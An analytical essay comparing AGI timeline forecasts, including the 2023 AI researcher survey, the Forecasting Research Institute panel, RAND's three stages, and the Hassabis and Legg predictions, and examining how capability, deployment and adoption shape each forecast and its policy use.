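In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals the year before, asking them about human-level AI in two ways (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024).

One question, which 1,714 people answered, was about *high-level machine intelligence*, which the survey defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other, which 774 people answered, was about *full automation of labor*, the point when it would be possible to build machines that do any job better and more cheaply than people. Both questions excluded work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption".

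| | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labor |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance by | 2027 | 2037 |
| 50% chance by | 2047 | 2116 |
| 50% chance by, in the 2022 survey | 2060 | 2164 |

Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average curve reaches 50% in 2047. People often call 2047 and 2116 medians, but neither is the middle respondent's answer.

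The survey also covered 39 narrower tasks. A task counted as feasible if a leading laboratory could build a system for it within a year, whether or not the laboratory chose to, so a task could be feasible before any such system existed.

These figures are now a record of what researchers believed in 2023. The researchers gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, by about 2050. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. An even chance by 2050 leaves room for an earlier success, but 24 years is a large miss. The miss has less bearing on the automation of labor, because a proof has to succeed only once.

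### Why the two dates are 69 years apart

The gap has appeared in every round of the survey. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the first round, gave a 50% chance of full automation within 122 years. Taken literally, the two definitions should give nearly the same date, because machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can do the tasks that make up every occupation. Full automation could even come first, since it requires only that the machines could be built.

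Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they suggest several:

- Only the question about machine intelligence told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption.
- Respondents to the other question first had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name an occupation that would be among the last to go. Thinking about hard cases may have pushed their dates back.
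- People may think of physical work when asked about occupations but not when asked about tasks.
- Some may have answered about adoption despite the instruction.

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) describe full automation of labor as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment", although the survey's wording requires only capability.

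The 10% dates suggest that adoption isn't the whole explanation. If respondents had added several decades for businesses to adopt the machines, the 10% date for full automation would be several decades later than the 10% date for machine intelligence, but it is only ten years later. Counting from 2023, full automation was 3.5 times as far away as machine intelligence at the 10% level (14 years against 4) and 3.9 times as far at the 50% level (93 against 24). Respondents seem to have multiplied the time to machine intelligence by a roughly constant factor rather than added a fixed period. However, a very uncertain adoption period could produce a similar pattern.

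The format of a question can by itself have a large effect on forecasts. Grace and colleagues asked half of the respondents for the year in which machine intelligence would reach a given probability, and the other half for its probability by a given year. Both groups were given the same definition, but the first group's answers put an even chance 17 years away and the second group's 34 years away.

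Nobody can therefore say how much of the 69-year gap reflects beliefs about adoption. As the questions were worded, none of it should, so economists can't use the gap to estimate how long businesses will take to adopt AGI.

### A newer panel that requires a product on sale

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of AI experts and *superforecasters*, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives their answers from April and May 2026. The institute defined AGI as a "commercially available" system that meets two conditions:

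- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor.

Forecasters estimated when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence existed. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming that it does, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

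The 2050 date isn't directly comparable with the 2023 survey's 2047, because it leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. Including that chance gives roughly a 40% probability of AGI by 2050 (0.80 × 0.50) and 60% by 2065, so the probability reaches 50% in the late 2050s. That is about ten years later than in the 2023 survey, even though the new definition leaves out physical work and allows a higher cost. Some of the difference may come from the requirement for a product on sale, the panel's membership, or how each survey's answers were combined.

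The cost condition also affects the date. The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) conservatively estimates that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a system that first did a job at 100 times the human cost would take about 2.2 years to reach five times that cost and 3.3 years to match it, so AGI could exist for two or three years before it met either survey's definition.

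The panel also answered a question that can be settled without a commercial product. METR measures the longest software task an AI model can complete at a given success rate, with length defined as the time a skilled person needs. The median expert expected the longest task at 80% success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. The result counted even though Anthropic had given the model only to selected organisations. If Mythos Preview had met every ability and cost condition for AGI, the panel could still have argued that it wasn't commercially available.

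Most of the experts evidently think AI can transform society without first becoming AGI. On another question, they gave an average 70% chance that by 2040 AI's impact would at least equal that of a "technology of the century" such as electricity. Their answers on AGI imply only about a 20% chance of it by 2039. The two figures are different kinds of average, but the gap between them is too large for that to matter much.

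### RAND's three stages

Sarma and colleagues separate the possible targets of a forecast into three stages:

1. **Capability existence:** a system with the ability exists for the first time, probably inside the company that built it.
2. **Operational deployment:** widely used products or workflows include the ability.
3. **Onset of societal transformation:** the ability measurably affects productivity, jobs, national security or relations between countries.

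Their example is a researcher who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts "no major labor impact until 2045". Both could be right, because the researcher is forecasting the first stage and the economist the third. Definitions don't explain every dispute, though. Sarma and colleagues add that people who share a definition, an employer and the same data still reach very different conclusions.

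The second stage is more demanding than most uses of "deployed". By 2023 the autonomous eye test had been on sale for five years without reaching it. Mythos Preview didn't reach it either, although its limited release probably counted as deployment under California's law. Settling a forecast with this stage would require a numerical threshold, such as a share of eligible patients or of working hours.

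The stages can also occur out of order. Anthropic and OpenAI used unreleased models to find weaknesses in cryptography, and these findings led the NSA to urge faster changes to sensitive government networks. Effects on national security belong to the third stage, but the models had not yet reached the second.

RAND's practical proposal is to tie each kind of policy to the stage that matters for it.

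| Policy | When to act | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | When someone demonstrates the capability | A model that can help to design a pathogen is dangerous before it is on sale |
| Research, talent and infrastructure | Continuously | The benefits take years, and stopping and starting is expensive |
| Jobs, training and education | When economic effects appear | Governments can measure lost jobs, wages and productivity |

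The first row is right in principle, but a government can act on a demonstration only if officials know about it. Sarma and colleagues therefore want officials to have trusted access to models before release, which goes further than the reporting duties in California's law.

The third row carries more risk. Waiting for evidence avoids mistakes such as closing radiology training in 2016. But legislatures need years to set up retraining or better unemployment insurance, and Sarma and colleagues concede that governments must do this before job losses appear. They also warn that if AI quickly automated many kinds of office work, retraining might fail because there would be too few new jobs to train for.

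### The case for defining AGI by potential

Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI*, which Meredith Ringel Morris, Shane Legg and colleagues first published in 2023, rates AI systems by how well they perform and how many kinds of task they can handle. One of its principles is that a definition of AGI should depend on a system's potential rather than its deployment, so a system that can do the required tasks at the required standard counts even if nobody uses it.

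The argument for leaving deployment out of a definition of AGI is that deployment faces obstacles unrelated to the technology. If a definition required AI to be doing half of all paid work, a court ruling, a strike or a licensing law could postpone AGI by ten years even if the software stayed the same. Two countries with the same system could also disagree about whether AGI existed. And a developer that wanted to claim AGI would have a reason to release a system before it was safe.

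This argument is persuasive for the word "AGI", but it holds only if testers can establish potential without deployment. Law and custom only partly explain the gap between demonstration and use in medicine and software. Realistic conditions or human judgement also revealed weaknesses that the first tests had not. The eye test missed more cases in clinics than on stored images, and maintainers would have rejected many AI-written patches that had passed the automatic tests.

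*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a later Google DeepMind paper whose authors include Morris and Legg, partly accepts this. It proposes testing AI systems on ten mental faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition, and comparing their scores with those of a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. A system could beat the median person on nine faculties and still fail at ordinary jobs because of the tenth. Burnell and colleagues say that such tests don't replace trials of the complete system in the setting where people will use it. They want to use the tests to explain a system's failures, and the trials to inform decisions about deployment and predict economic effects.

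A sensible compromise is to define AGI by what a system can do and to require evidence from realistic work. For example, a hospital could run a system on real cases for a year without letting its answers affect any patient. That would test the system's capabilities thoroughly without deploying it in the legal sense.

### Whether effects wait for adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI changes the economy only as fast as people and organisations adopt it, and that adoption is much slower than invention. On this view, the date when a laboratory first has AGI matters less than most forecasts suggest.

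Their main precedent is electricity. Sarma and colleagues cite their essay, among other research, for the finding that productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electric power. Replacing a steam engine with an electric motor achieved little until owners rearranged the whole factory around electric power.

Several of the cases above fit the argument. Clinics still rarely used autonomous eye tests years after regulators cleared the first one, and programmers who adopted AI tools saved far more code changes but released only somewhat more software.

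Critics reply that software spreads faster than electric motors. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. This reply is weak on its own, because people can sign up for a chatbot without changing how their employers work. A stronger version is that AGI would speed up its own adoption. It could learn how a company operates, connect itself to old systems and fix its own mistakes, while firms that held back would lose ground to competitors.

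How much a capable AI system could speed up its own adoption depends on what causes the delay. An agent could write the missing documentation that held back coding agents at some of the companies in the Chalmers interviews, but it could not shorten the two years that doctors must wait to count the cancers a screening round missed. Suppose that adopting AI in a field takes 12 years, six to fit the technology into existing work and six to wait for patients' outcomes and officials' decisions. A system that made the first part ten times faster would cut the total to 6.6 years. Making that part a thousand times faster would save only about seven more months. After that, adoption speeds up only if people decide to accept less evidence or less supervision.

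The argument that AI can speed up its own adoption is strongest where nobody needs permission to adopt it and mistakes do little harm, as in much office software, and weakest in medicine. Past adoption rates can't show whether the argument holds for office work, because no earlier technology could help install itself.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also applies less to effects that need few users. A mathematical proof is available to everyone once one model has found it, and one laboratory can use its own model to speed up AI research. Sarma and colleagues describe a future in which AI abilities grow quickly inside laboratories while the rest of the economy changes slowly. Outsiders who watched only productivity statistics would notice very little of that growth.

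In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked respondents, including economists and AI specialists, to forecast the economy under three scenarios for AI progress by 2030. They told respondents that the scenarios described capabilities, not adoption. In the fastest scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. This design let the researchers separate disagreement about AI's abilities from disagreement about the effects of those abilities. The results suggest that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they expected different effects from the same abilities.

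Economists forecast annual growth of only 3.5% even in the fastest scenario. They expected 55% of adults to be working or looking for work by 2050, down from 62%. The experts as a whole attributed about half of such a fall, or some 10 million lost jobs, to AI. These forecasts could be wrong in either direction, but they show that someone can accept a very early date for AGI and still expect a familiar economy decades later.

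### Which stage Hassabis and Legg are forecasting

In October 2026 Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said he expected AGI within two to three years, or between late 2028 and late 2029. Earlier in the year he had said three to five years. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) relays the forecast from a *Wall Street Journal* profile and explains that by AGI Hassabis means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities.

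A forecast that an AI system will pass Hassabis's proposed "Einstein Test" is a forecast of demonstration, not deployment. Researchers would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. A laboratory could run the test privately and pass it without any customers using the system. As Kanchwala describes it, the test sets no success rate, so a single correct derivation might be enough.

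Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, uses two thresholds, described in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. *Minimal AGI* can handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform. *Full AGI* covers all of human cognition, including exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, and Legg expected it three to six years after minimal AGI. Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* reports that on 25 November 2026 he put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%.

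Hassabis and Legg give similar headline dates, but for different systems. Hassabis's definition of AGI includes a test of scientific genius and matches what Legg calls full AGI. Legg expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, so if minimal AGI arrived at the end of 2027, full AGI would follow between the end of 2030 and the end of 2033. That is one to five years later than Hassabis expects it, unless Legg has shortened the interval since that interview.

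| Forecast | What must happen | Must outsiders have access? | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, machine intelligence | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | No | 50% by 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues, full automation | Machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply | No | 50% by 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | A product outperforms most professionals at non-physical work, and most of the panel agrees | Yes | 2050, if before 2100 |
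| Hassabis, AGI | A system has the full range of human cognitive abilities | No | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
| Legg, minimal AGI | A system handles the cognitive tasks most people typically perform | No | 65% before 2028 |

Hassabis and Legg know more than most forecasters about what unreleased models can do, which helps them predict the first stage. They also work for a company that benefits if investors and recruits believe AGI is near. Sarma and colleagues warn that the firms making the boldest forecasts are often those spending the most on AI, so their spending doesn't independently confirm the forecasts.

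Knowledge of unreleased models is much less useful for predicting how quickly hospitals, courts and school systems will change. Google DeepMind treats the consequences of AGI as a separate subject. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company launched an institute in September 2026 to study what follows AGI, from safety to sharing the gains from growth. A hospital that cuts its training places because Hassabis expects AGI by 2029 is also relying on a forecast about adoption, which he did not make.
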